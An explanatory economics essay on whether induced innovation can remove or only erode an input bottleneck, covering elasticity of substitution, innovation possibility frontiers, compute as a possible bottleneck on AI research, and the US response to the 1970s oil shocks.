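# Whether induced innovation can remove a bottleneck or only erode it

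## What is the difference between removing a bottleneck and eroding it?

Induced innovation is invention aimed at using less of an input because it has become scarce or expensive. Economists have written about it since the 1930s, mostly in relation to labour, land and energy, and some now ask about the computing power that AI companies use for research. Induced innovation matters most when the input is a bottleneck, meaning that its limited supply holds output down even when other inputs are plentiful. Scarcity then gives people a reason to look for ways to reduce their need for the input, but how far they can do so is an open question.

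Suppose a bakery has one oven that is full all day, so hiring more bakers adds no bread. The owner can get more out of each hour of oven time with tighter scheduling or flatter loaves that bake faster. Output rises, but dough needs some minimum time in the heat, so there is still a limit, though a higher one, on the number of loaves per day. If the bakers could instead always find another way to save oven time by using ever more labour per loaf, bread output could grow without limit from a single oven, though the bakery would still need that oven and pay dearly for it. Both kinds of change erode the bottleneck, because they save oven time but still require the oven. The bakers would remove the bottleneck if they switched to flatbread cooked on a griddle, because they would no longer need the oven.

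The idea that a high price itself sets off this kind of search goes back to the British economist John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), he wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that economises on whatever has become expensive. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, thinks Hicks was probably the first to discuss the issue. Hicks's remark explains which input inventors will try to save, but not how far they can reduce the need for it. That second question requires some definitions.

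### How much does output depend on an input?

A production function is a rule that gives the most output obtainable from given amounts of inputs. Let X stand for the plentiful input and C for the scarce one. The simplest rule has fixed proportions:

Y = min(aX, bC)

Output Y is the smaller of aX and bC, where a is the output that one unit of X can support and b is the output that one unit of C can support. The input requirement of C, the amount needed for one unit of output, is 1/b. If a and b both equal 1 and a producer has 100 units of X but only 1 of C, output is 1 and the other 99 units of X go unused.

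Most production is more flexible than that, and the elasticity of substitution measures how flexible. Hicks and the economist Joan Robinson each introduced the concept in the early 1930s. *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?* (Knoblach and Stöckl, 2019) presents both definitions, of which Robinson's is the more intuitive. If output is held constant and the price of one input rises by 1% relative to the other, the elasticity is the percentage by which producers change the ratio in which they use the two. So if C becomes 10% more expensive relative to X and producers raise the ratio of X to C by about 10%, the elasticity is 1. If they raise it by only 5%, the elasticity is 0.5. If they cannot change the ratio at all (fixed proportions), it is 0.

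The elasticity also determines how the cost share of C, the fraction of total cost spent on it, changes as C gets scarcer. At an elasticity of 1, the cut in quantity cancels the rise in price, so the share does not change. Below 1, producers cannot cut back enough to offset the higher price, so the share rises. Above 1, it falls. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a producer who minimises costs and whose output doubles when all inputs double, an input's cost share equals the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. If an input accounts for 5% of costs, 1% more of it raises output by only about 0.05%, so it is hardly a bottleneck at the margin. If it accounts for 95%, the same increase raises output by about 0.95%, and the other inputs together add very little.

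One formula covers the whole range of elasticities. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, an essay on the concept and its history, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. With equal weights on the two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function is

Y = [½X^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). The parameter ρ can take any value up to 1. As ρ falls towards minus infinity the elasticity goes to 0 and the formula turns into fixed proportions. As ρ approaches 0 the elasticity approaches 1, and output becomes the square root of X times C, a case of what economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes and simply add up.

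### Three outcomes

If the supply of C is fixed at 1 and X grows from 1 to 100, output starts at 1 whatever the elasticity, but its final level varies greatly with the elasticity. The cost shares below assume that each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output.

| Elasticity | ρ | Output at X = 100 | C needed per unit of output | Cost share of C | Ceiling on output as X grows without limit |
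|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 99% | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 76% | 16 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 7.5 | 0.13 | 63% | 512 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 50% | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.03 | 9% | none |

The rows with an elasticity between 0 and 1 are cases of erosion with a ceiling. The input requirement falls, but a fixed supply of C still caps output at some finite level. (At exactly 0 the ceiling is there without any erosion.) The height of the cap follows from the formula in two steps. When ρ is negative, X^ρ is the same as 1 divided by X^|ρ|, which shrinks to nothing as X grows. That leaves Y = (½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), which with C = 1 is ½ raised to the power 1/ρ, or

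ceiling = 2^(1/|ρ|)

At an elasticity of 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is 2 to the fourth power, or 16. Output approaches it slowly, reaching 5.3 after a hundredfold increase in X, about 11 after a ten-thousandfold increase, and about 14 after a millionfold increase.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the bottleneck erodes and output has no ceiling. With C fixed at one unit, every hundredfold increase in X multiplies output by 10. But C remains necessary, because output is zero without it, and it always accounts for half of all costs, however little of it each unit of output contains. Doubling the supply of C would still raise output by 41%.

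When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the bottleneck can be removed because producers can do without C. At an elasticity of 2, 100 units of X yield 25 units of output without any C, compared with 30 with it. Knoblach and Stöckl call such inputs "inessential." The proportional loss is small only when X is abundant, however. With only 1 unit of X, losing C would cut output from 1 to 0.25.

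It therefore matters a great deal whether the elasticity is above or below 1, but in practice an elasticity slightly below 1 can be treated as 1 for most purposes. At 0.9 the ceiling is already 512 times the starting output, and at 0.95 it is above 500,000 times. A producer who expects to grow tenfold would never notice a cap of that size. At 0.5, by contrast, output can never more than double.

The ceiling also depends on C's starting share of costs, so it means little unless that share is reported with it. Equal weights assume the share is half. If it is w instead, the ceiling becomes (1/w)^(1/|ρ|). At an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling is 16 for an input that starts with half of costs and 10,000 for one that starts with a tenth.

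Economists have studied the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour more than that of any other pair of inputs. Knoblach and Stöckl collected 852 estimates for the US economy as a whole, from 49 studies published between 1961 and 2017. Most of the estimates lie between zero and somewhat above 1. They judge that the better methods increasingly favour a range of 0.40 to 0.70, which is well below 1 and so implies a ceiling on output. Under the equal-weight formula, that ceiling is only about 1.6 to 5 times the starting output.

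Those caps should not be read as forecasts, because the estimates come from economies in which the ratio of the two inputs moved over a narrow range, while a cap describes what happens when one input grows without bound. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that applies the same formula to AI research, calls such extrapolation "truly heroic" and points out that the studies often cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio. Nobody has tested whether the elasticity stays constant when the ratio changes a thousandfold.

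### Why the elasticity measured today does not settle the matter

An elasticity estimated over a year or two mostly reflects the techniques already in use. Induced innovation changes those techniques, so the estimate may not hold over longer periods.

In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Jones (2003) describes each technique as a recipe that combines a set amount of capital with each worker to produce a set amount of output. In the extreme version he analyses, every recipe has an elasticity of substitution of 0, so extra capital adds nothing to output under a given recipe. But when one input becomes abundant, a producer can look for a recipe that suits the new mix. The smooth curve that economists draw as the production function therefore summarises many recipes, and its long-run elasticity depends on how easily people can find new ones.

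Suppose the existing technique needs 1 unit of X and 1 of C per unit of output. With 100 units of X and 1 of C, output is 1. Then someone invents a technique that needs 10 units of X but only a tenth of a unit of C per unit of output. With the same supplies, output is now 10. Neither technique allows any substitution between X and C, but switching from the old one to the new one produces exactly the gain that the table shows for an elasticity of 1. An economist who had observed only the old technique would have measured an elasticity of 0 and predicted that adding X could never raise output.

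Equipment produces the same gap between the short run and the long run. Knoblach and Stöckl describe a family of "putty-clay" models, in which a firm can choose almost any mix of machinery and labour before it builds a machine (the putty). Once the machine is built, the mix is fixed until the firm replaces it (the clay). In one model they cite, the elasticity is well above 1 before the investment and 0 after it. So a low measured elasticity may mean that substitution is impossible, or only that firms have not yet replaced their old machines.

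Hicks counted invention as one channel of substitution, alongside wider use of known methods and shifts in what consumers buy. On his view, the long-run elasticity includes whatever inventors come up with in response to the scarcity. That makes it the relevant number here, but also much harder to observe. Jones argues that the elasticities in published studies mostly reflect short-run behaviour. If he is right, they probably understate the long-run elasticity, though we can't tell by how much from his argument alone.

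Invention can also work without altering the elasticity. In the fixed-proportions formula, inventors can raise b, the output that each unit of C supports. They can do the same in the constant-elasticity formula, where replacing C with bC raises every ceiling in proportion to b. At an elasticity of 0.8 and equal weights, the ceiling becomes 16 times b. A ceiling computed from today's techniques is therefore the most that substitution can achieve while b stays fixed. If b can keep rising indefinitely, so can output, even with an elasticity below 1. But with X abundant, output can then grow only about as fast as b does, so growth would still be limited by how quickly inventors learn to save the scarce input.

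The long-run question is therefore more about invention than about substitution in the usual sense. If natural law sets a minimum amount of C per unit of output, b has a maximum and the ceiling returns. If inventors can keep raising b, the answer depends on what they give up to do so, a trade-off that economists call the innovation possibility frontier. Removing the bottleneck requires a recipe without C, which no increase in b can provide.

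### Why the question arises for AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do part of the work of improving AI. If that continues, research labour could become plentiful, and the scarce input might be experimental compute. This is the computing power a company spends on research runs, not on the final training of a released model or on running the AI systems that do the research. Cunningham and colleagues list it as a possible bottleneck on AI progress if AI capabilities and experimental compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the other. Output here is the pace at which AI methods improve, so a ceiling would limit how fast AI progresses, not how far it could eventually go.

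Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they used raw computing power as the input, they got 2.58, which, taken at face value, would mean that AI research could do without additional compute. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got a value statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that no number of automated researchers could speed up the research at all. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues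 call the findings inconclusive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI labour might replace human labour in research, explicitly leaves out this bottleneck.

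## How does the shape of the innovation possibility frontier limit the response?

Inventors can raise b, the output that each unit of the scarce input C supports, but usually by giving up some improvement in a, the output that each unit of the plentiful input X supports. Researchers who work on saving C are not working on saving X, and a recipe that needs very little C may need a great deal of X. Economists call this trade-off the innovation possibility frontier, the set of best available combinations of improvement in different inputs. Some draw it between the growth rates of a and b, to show how fast inventors can improve each in a given year, while others draw it between their levels, to show what recipes exist at one moment. The two versions lead to different conclusions about whether scarcity puts a ceiling on output.

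### Which input will inventors try to save?

The economist Charles Kennedy introduced the growth-rate version in 1964. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, restates it in modern notation. Let g_a and g_b be the yearly growth rates of a and b, and let s be C's share of costs. If the quantities of both inputs stay the same, output grows at the rate

R = (1 − s)g_a + s·g_b

because an improvement counts in proportion to the share of the input it saves. Kennedy assumed that firms choose the point on the frontier where R is largest, which is also where unit costs fall fastest. In Acemoglu's restatement the frontier slopes down and bows outward, so each further bit of C-saving costs more X-saving than the last.

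At the best point, a small move along the frontier leaves R unchanged. What firms gain on one input, weighted by its cost share, just offsets what they lose on the other. So the amount of g_b that firms must give up for one more point of g_a has to equal (1 − s)/s. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the frontier in per cent per year is

g_b = 3 − 0.5g_a − 0.25g_a²

Its slope is then 0.5 + 0.5g_a, and setting that equal to (1 − s)/s gives the following choices.

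| Cost share of C | (1 − s)/s | Growth of b | Growth of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.25% | 1% |
| 67% | 0.5 | 3% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 3.19% | −0.5% |

The larger C's share of costs, the more inventors concentrate on it. At a share of 80%, they even accept recipes that use slightly more X. This agrees with Hicks's remark about expensive inputs, except that the search is guided by an input's share of costs rather than by its price alone. An expensive input can still attract little research if firms use so little of it that it hardly affects their costs.

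### Why success weakens the incentive

Kennedy's rule for choosing a point on the frontier takes the cost share as given. In 1965 Paul Samuelson, and also Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps, completed the model by letting inventions change the share. With the constant-elasticity production function and equal weights, the ratio of the two cost shares is

s/(1 − s) = (bC/aX)^ρ

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, ρ is negative, and a rise in b lowers C's share of costs. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, ρ is −1. If C starts with 80% of costs, doubling b cuts its share to 67%, and doubling b again cuts it to 50%. Using 1% less C per unit of output saves 0.8% of total costs at the start but only 0.5% after both doublings, so each rise in b weakens the incentive to save more C.

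Growing scarcity pushes the other way. If X grows while C stays fixed, C's share rises and the incentive recovers. The share stops moving only when bC and aX grow at the same rate, which for a fixed supply of C means

g_b = g_a + growth of X

Suppose X grows by 3% a year. On the frontier above, the condition holds only where a is constant, b grows by 3% and C accounts for two-thirds of costs. If C's share starts at 80%, b outpaces a by 3.7 percentage points a year, which is more than the growth of X, so the share falls. If it starts at 50%, the gap is only 1.25 points and the share rises. Wherever it starts, the share settles at two-thirds, the value that matches the slope of the frontier at that point.

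Drandakis and Phelps applied this to an economy with a fixed labour force, where people save and invest a constant fraction of output. In the long run, capital grows in step with output, all invention goes into saving labour, and labour keeps a constant share of income. They found that the economy converges to this state if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is below 1. If it is above 1, a labour-saving improvement raises labour's share, which attracts more labour-saving research, and the economy moves away from this state.

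The result implies that innovation can erode a bottleneck enough for output to grow without limit, but doesn't remove it. In the example, output grows by 3% a year forever on a fixed supply of C, even though the elasticity is below 1, while C stays necessary and keeps two-thirds of costs. The frontier limits how fast output can grow. If X grows by 3.5% a year instead of 3%, b grows by 3.15% and C's share settles at 76%. On this frontier, b can grow by at most 3.25% a year. Once X grows faster than 4.25% a year, C's share climbs towards 100% and output growth approaches 3.25%, however fast X grows.

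The cost share may take a long time to settle. Stiglitz (2006), in *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change*, analyses a version with fixed proportions and unemployment. If production uses too much capital per unit of output, the economy creates too few jobs, unemployment rises and wages fall. Firms then look for ways to save capital instead of labour, and employment recovers. This process can overshoot, so employment and capital per unit of output may swing before they settle. A low cost share in one decade is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck has been permanently removed.

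### What if inventors choose from a menu of recipes?

Now suppose that research has already produced a menu of recipes, each with fixed proportions, so that a recipe with productivities a and b yields min(aX, bC). The best recipes on the menu satisfy

a^ω + b^ω = 1

where ω (omega) sets the curvature. Producers pick the recipe that gives the most output from the X and C they have. The long-run production function follows in four steps.

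1. The best recipe leaves neither input idle, so aX = bC. If aX were larger, some X would go unused, and a recipe with a lower a and a higher b would yield more.
2. Both sides then equal output, which means a = Y/X and b = Y/C.
3. Substituting these into the frontier gives (Y/X)^ω + (Y/C)^ω = 1, or Y^ω(X^−ω + C^−ω) = 1.
4. Solving for output gives Y = (X^−ω + C^−ω)^(−1/ω).

Apart from the weights, this is the constant-elasticity production function with ρ = −ω. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so here

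long-run elasticity = 1/(1 + ω)

All of this flexibility comes from switching between recipes.

The meaning of ω is easier to see in terms of input requirements. Let x = 1/a be the amount of X that a recipe needs per unit of output, and c = 1/b the amount of C.

| ω | Long-run elasticity | Menu of recipes | What happens as producers use less C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/x + 1/c = 1 | c cannot fall below 1, and x grows without limit as c approaches 1 |
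| 0 | 1 | x × c = constant | c can fall towards 0, but x grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 2 | √x + √c = 1 | c reaches 0 when x = 1 |

When ω is positive, b can never exceed 1, so every unit of output needs at least one unit of C. Output therefore cannot exceed the supply of C, however much X there is. With C fixed at 1, this ceiling is 2^(1/ω) times the output when X also equals 1, as in the earlier ceiling formula.

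The formula a^ω + b^ω = 1 does not work at ω = 0, but the limiting shape is a frontier on which a times b is constant. Economists call it log-linear because it is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Halving the need for C always doubles the need for X, no matter how little C the recipe already contains. So innovation can erode the bottleneck without limit, but producers will always need some C.

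When ω is between 0 and −1, a recipe can cut its use of C to zero and still need only a finite amount of X per unit of output. At ω = −0.5, for example, output is (√X + √C)². With 100 units of X and 1 of C, output is 121, and it falls only to 100 as C falls to zero. The menu includes a recipe that makes one unit of output from one unit of X and no C, so innovation can remove the bottleneck.

This kind of ceiling can rise, because the menu describes only the recipes known at one time. If further research raises the right-hand side of the frontier from 1 to N, output at every combination of inputs rises by a factor of N^(1/ω), and so does the ceiling. A frontier between growth rates instead describes how fast the menu improves. In Kennedy's version, the rate of improvement never diminishes, so any ceiling keeps rising. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of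 Technical Change*, calls the two kinds of frontier "conceptually different". With a frontier between growth rates, researchers decide which kind of idea to look for, whereas with a frontier between levels, they search without direction and find recipes that each combine some a with some b, and producers then choose among them.

### How far can the long-run elasticity exceed today's?

Most real techniques allow some substitution even before anyone redesigns them. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2018), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, derive the long-run elasticity for that more general case. Writing σ_SR and σ_LR for the short-run and long-run elasticities, their result is

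σ_LR = σ_SR + (1 − σ_SR)²/(1 − σ_SR − η)

The parameter η (eta) measures how the frontier between levels bends on logarithmic axes. It is 0 if the frontier is straight, negative if it bows outward and positive if it bows inward. For the frontier in the previous derivation, η equals −ω, and setting the short-run elasticity to 0 again gives 1/(1 + ω). The formula holds as long as η is less than 1 − σ_SR. If the frontier bows inward more than that, firms do best at an extreme rather than with a mix of the two inputs.

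If the short-run elasticity is 0.5, a frontier with η = −0.5 raises it to 0.75 in the long run, a straight one raises it to 1, and one with η = 0.25 raises it to 1.5. The long-run elasticity is never lower than the short-run one. Rearranging the formula gives something more useful:

σ_LR − 1 = η(1 − σ_SR)/(1 − σ_SR − η)

When the short-run elasticity is below 1, the right-hand side has the same sign as η. Whether the long-run elasticity is above or below 1 therefore depends entirely on which way the frontier bends, and we cannot determine it from an estimate of the short-run elasticity, however precise.

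León-Ledesma and Satchi also model the delay. A firm loses some output while it changes its technique, and bigger changes lose it more, so it moves along the frontier gradually.

León-Ledesma and Satchi put a version with a log-linear frontier into a model of the US economy and found that it closely matched the short- and medium-run movements of labour's share of income. This shows that a low short-run elasticity and a long-run elasticity of 1 can fit the same data, but it does not measure the frontier. They chose the log-linear shape because the shares of labour and capital look roughly constant over the long run, in US data from 1929 to 2011 and UK data from 1921 to 2012. They acknowledge that some economists see a rising capital share in recent data, which would imply a long-run elasticity above 1. What holds for labour and capital may also not hold for energy or computing power.

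### Where might the frontier's shape come from?

Jones derives the shape of the frontier from a model in which research finds recipes at random, and the a and b of each recipe come from two independent Pareto distributions. Under a Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding a threshold falls by the same factor every time the threshold doubles. If the exponent is 2, each doubling cuts the probability to a quarter.

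With exponents α for a and β for b, the probability that a random recipe beats both thresholds is proportional to a^−α × b^−β. Combinations that are equally hard to find therefore lie on a curve where a^α × b^β is constant, which is a log-linear frontier. After N attempts, the best recipe yields on average an output proportional to

(N × X^α × C^β)^(1/(α + β))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, with an elasticity of 1. C's cost share is β/(α + β), so it is small when β is small. A small β means that recipes that save a lot of C are relatively common. More research also raises output, but slowly. If both exponents are 2, doubling output through research alone takes 16 times as many attempts.

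In this model, producers choose the recipe that suits their supplies, and that choice alone raises the elasticity from 0 to 1, without anyone aiming research at the scarce input. The result is attractive for any input that looks like a bottleneck today, and it also figures in the debate about AI research. But it depends on the two assumptions about the distributions.

Jones uses Pareto distributions because of a 1997 finding by the economist Samuel Kortum. Kortum showed that models in which people search for ideas produce steady exponential growth only if ideas, or at least the best ones, come from a Pareto distribution. This is a reason to assume a Pareto distribution if growth has been steady and will remain so. But a Pareto distribution has no upper limit, so the assumption rules out any minimum requirement of C from the start.

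The independence assumption is more fragile. In *A New Class of Production Functions*, Growiec (2006) keeps the Pareto distributions but lets a and b be correlated across recipes. The parameter δ (delta) measures their dependence and is 0 when they are independent. When both distributions have the same exponent α and each recipe has nearly fixed proportions, the long-run elasticity becomes 1/(1 + αδ), which is the earlier formula with ω = αδ. The table uses α = 5, a value from Growiec's illustrations, and gives both inputs equal weight.

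| δ | ω | Long-run elasticity | Ceiling, relative to output with equal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| −0.1 | −0.5 | 2 | none, and C is dispensable |

If δ is positive, recipes that are unusually good at saving C tend to be good at saving X as well. Recipes that excel only at saving C are then rare compared with good all-round ones, so producers gain little by specialising when C becomes scarce. Even a very weak correlation brings the ceiling back. In the family of distributions that Growiec uses, a δ of 0.05 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.02, which is too small to detect in practice. The ceiling at that value is 16 times the starting output. A producer planning to grow fivefold would stay below it, but would be nearly as well off as under independence only if X were very abundant. At a δ of 0.5, which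 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.2, switching recipes hardly helps.

If δ is negative, recipes that save one input tend to waste the other. The elasticity is then above 1, and producers can do without C. But Growiec points out that the frontier can move outward only up to a limit, beyond which any recipe that improved on one input would be worse on the other. In this family of distributions, the conditions that make an input dispensable also end general progress.

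Growiec notes that Jones gives no reason for assuming independence and that there is no empirical evidence on how a and b are related. Without such evidence, an elasticity of exactly 1 is best treated as a convenient middle case, since it doesn't follow just from people discovering techniques by searching. Energy is one of the few inputs for which economists have tried to estimate a frontier.

### Does each saving leave the next one just as easy?

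In the growth-rate model, the long-run result depends on the frontier staying where it is. In the earlier example b grows by 3% a year, so after a century each unit of C supports about 19 times as much output, yet in the model the next 3% is exactly as easy to get as the first. William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that the shape of the model's frontier does not depend on the path taken to reach it, as Kemp-Benedict (2024) summarises the point in *Cost share-induced technological change*. If inventors find the easy savings first, a century of C-saving ought to make further C-saving harder. Kemp-Benedict thinks the objection effectively ended the research programme of the 1960s.

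The objection is serious for anyone using the model to show that bottlenecks can erode without limit. Samuelson, Drandakis and Phelps showed how cost shares would settle if b could keep growing at an undiminished rate, but they did not show that it can. *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* (Christian, 1993) reports a related complaint, which Samuelson shared, that economists had replaced an unexplained set of production possibilities with an unexplained set of innovation possibilities and were little closer to a theory of invention.

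One way forward was to model the cost of research. Kamien and Schwartz (1968), in *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change*, had already found that the best research direction for a firm with a fixed budget depends on input prices, its initial technology and the relative costs of different kinds of improvement. Binswanger (1974), in *A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation*, also let firms choose how much to spend. He modeled research as repeated sampling, like testing seed varieties and keeping the best one. Each extra trial raises the expected best result by less than the one before, so firms stop when another trial would cost more than they expect it to save, usually well short of what science would allow.

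In Binswanger's model, a rise in the cost of labour can make technical change less labour-saving if the research budget is not fixed. More expensive labour raises the return on all research that saves some labour, including research that mainly saves capital, and firms may expand that research more. So Hicks's rule holds only under certain conditions. Binswanger also concludes that economists should abandon Kennedy's concept of a stable frontier, because real research could produce one only under very restrictive conditions. He has to assume diminishing returns to research, because with constant returns firms could reduce an input requirement to zero.

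Acemoglu revived the idea with a different account of who pays for research. He identifies a basic flaw in the older models: their firms maximise the current rate of cost reduction, not profit. If doubling all inputs doubles output with existing techniques, doubling the inputs and also improving the techniques more than doubles it. A firm that could do both at fixed prices would want to expand without limit, so a competitive market has no equilibrium. In Acemoglu's version, separate companies with monopoly power develop technologies and sell them to producers.

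These companies care about the price of what their technology helps to make, which favours the scarce input, and about how many users it will have, which favours the abundant one. Acemoglu's equations imply that the reward for C-saving technology, relative to X-saving technology, is proportional to

(b/a)^(−1/σ) × (X/C)^((1 − σ)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling X doubles the relative reward for saving C, while doubling b relative to a cuts it to a quarter. So the incentive still weakens with success when companies maximise profit. At an elasticity of 2, doubling X reduces the relative reward for saving C by about 29%. Research then follows the abundant input, and scarcity no longer attracts invention.

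Acemoglu (2001), in *Directed Technical Change*, also considers what he calls state dependence, meaning that earlier research on each input affects how productive further research on it is. Suppose a fixed team works on saving C while a stays constant. If the team builds only on earlier C-saving work, b can grow at a steady rate indefinitely. If it also needs fresh ideas from X-saving research, which has stalled, the growth rate of b falls towards zero. Steady growth that comes entirely from saving one input therefore requires "an extreme amount of state dependence in R&D" (Acemoglu, quoted in Kemp-Benedict).

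This answers Nordhaus only in part. Acemoglu explains who does the research and why, and his model lets past research affect future research. But in the extreme case, a given team always adds the same percentage to b, however far b has already risen. Kennedy's frontier makes the same assumption that savings never get harder to find. Acemoglu's model therefore shows what must be true for the bottleneck from a scarce input to keep eroding at a steady pace without limit, but we need evidence to tell whether it is true of any particular input.

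The link between cost shares and the direction of invention does not depend on a frontier. In Kemp-Benedict's model, firms come across possible changes near their current practices and adopt those that are profitable enough, rather than optimising. In the simplest version, they adopt a change if its productivity gains and losses, weighted by cost shares, add up to more than zero. Suppose a change raises the productivity of C by 2% and lowers that of X by 2%. If C has 60% of costs, the gain is 1.2% and the loss 0.8%, so the firm adopts it. If C has 40%, the firm rejects it. Productivity therefore tends to rise faster for inputs with large cost shares, even though nobody has aimed research at them.

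Kemp-Benedict fitted a model of this type to historical data for India, China and the United States and found a reasonable match. This result supports the view that inventors' attention moves away from an input as its cost share falls, whether or not Kennedy's frontier exists. But the model assumes that the possible productivity gains available to firms are normally distributed, so it cannot be used to test whether opportunities to save a scarce input eventually run out.

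## What happened when energy became scarce?

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their exports, and by early 1974 the price of crude oil had roughly quadrupled. It rose steeply again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Almost every industry uses energy, so the two shocks are an unusually good test of induced innovation across a whole economy. The economists John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson have studied how the United States responded in a series of papers since 2012. In their work fossil energy is the scarce input C, and capital and labour together are the plentiful input X.

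### How can economists measure energy-saving technology?

No statistical office records how well an economy's techniques save energy, so Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, infer it from US data on output, capital, employment, fossil fuel use and fuel prices from 1949 to 2009. They combine coal, oil and natural gas into one measure of energy. They leave out fuel for private cars because GDP does not count the driving people do for themselves.

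They use the constant-elasticity production function, with a bundle of capital and labour as one input and energy as the other. The productivity of the bundle is A, and the productivity of energy is A_E (the a and b of the earlier formulas). If E is energy use, σ the elasticity of substitution and s energy's share of costs, the function implies

A_E = constant × (Y/E) × s^(−σ/(1−σ))

Y/E is output per unit of energy. The last term corrects for ordinary substitution. When energy becomes more expensive, firms may use more capital and labour in its place, which raises Y/E without any new technique. If the elasticity is below 1, energy's cost share also rises, and the correction removes the part of the gain that came from substitution.

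The size of the correction depends heavily on the elasticity. If energy's cost share doubles while output per unit of energy stays the same, the formula implies that A_E falls by 94% at an elasticity of 0.8, by half at 0.5, and by 0.3% at 0.0044.

Energy's share of US income was around 3% in 1949, drifted down until the first oil shock, jumped, and then fell sharply between 1981 and the late 1990s. If the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs were 0.8, those swings would imply that energy-saving technology improved more than 500-fold between 1980 and 1998, including a rise of 350% in a single year. Hassler and colleagues call this series "rather nonsensical" as a description of technology. They therefore assume that energy-saving technology and the technology that saves capital and labor each follow a steady trend with random yearly deviations, and estimate the elasticity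 that fits the data with the smallest deviations. The estimate is 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so it is not statistically distinguishable from 0. Only elasticities below about 0.05 produce a plausible series for technology.

Their low elasticity could result from their assumption that technology changes smoothly. Känzig and Williamson (2025), in *Unraveling the Drivers of Energy-saving Technical Change*, instead estimate the elasticity from what firms did when disruptions to oil supply changed the cost of energy. They reason that such disruptions are unlikely to change energy-saving technology within the same quarter. Using quarterly US data from 1976 to 2022, they get an elasticity of 0.026, and their alternative specifications give between 0.006 and 0.045. Two quite different methods thus indicate that, in the short run, the US economy uses energy in almost fixed proportions.

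At an elasticity this low, A_E is practically the same as output per unit of fossil energy. Hassler and colleagues find that it grew by 0.15% a year up to 1973 and by 2.44% a year afterwards. Its growth after 1973 also followed energy prices. It grew by 3.69% a year between 1973 and 1981, by 1.80% while prices fell between 1982 and 1998, and by 2.35% as prices rose again.

Because the measure is close to output per unit of energy, it would also rise if the economy moved from steel to software, or from coal to wind power. Känzig and Williamson found that neither the changing mix of industries nor the growth of renewables can account for the acceleration. In *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, Casey (2017) traces the fall in the energy intensity of US output to machines and household appliances that need less energy to run, and finds that better conversion of fuel into electricity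 contributed little. These efficiency gains are the kind of change that the theory of induced innovation describes.

### What did the savings cost?

The two productivity series nearly mirror each other. A grew relatively fast until about 1970 and then slowed, while A_E did the opposite. Hassler and colleagues smoothed out the short-term movements in both and estimated the relation between their growth rates, in per cent a year, as

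g_E = 2.26 − 1.23g_A

Each extra point of growth in A went with 1.23 points less growth in A_E. The paper interprets this relationship as an innovation possibility frontier between growth rates, like Kennedy's. In support, it cites the economist David Popp, who found a correlation of −0.41 between spending on energy research and spending on other research.

The slope alone determines energy's long-run cost share, because at the best point on Kennedy's frontier the slope equals (1 − s)/s. Hassler and colleagues have a more elaborate model, in which a planner chooses how much to invest, how much oil to burn and how to divide the research. In the long run, however, they arrive at the same condition:

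(1 − s)/s = 1.23, so s = 1/(1 + 1.23) ≈ 45%

The amount of oil left in the ground does not affect energy's share in this calculation. If the stock were twice as large, the economy would burn twice as much each year at half the price and spend the same amount on energy. The share therefore measures how hard it is to save energy.

A share of 45% is about ten times the share that the United States spent on fossil energy in the post-war decades. To keep the share near its historical level, the slope would have to be about 20. The intercept, 2.26, does not fit the paper's averages. When A grows at its average rate of 1.31% a year, the line gives growth of 0.65% for A_E, but the paper's average is 1.49%. This casts doubt on the paper's forecast that consumption will grow by 1.07% a year in the long run, but not on the 45% share, which depends only on the slope.

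Hassler and colleagues thought that an energy bill this large would push people to develop other sources. They therefore solved a second version of the model, in which workers can produce energy indefinitely at a constant labour cost per unit, as with abundant coal or a renewable source. In this version, energy's long-run share was 29% and consumption grew 1.9% a year. The result is less informative about bottlenecks, because the economy can always get more energy by moving workers into producing it.

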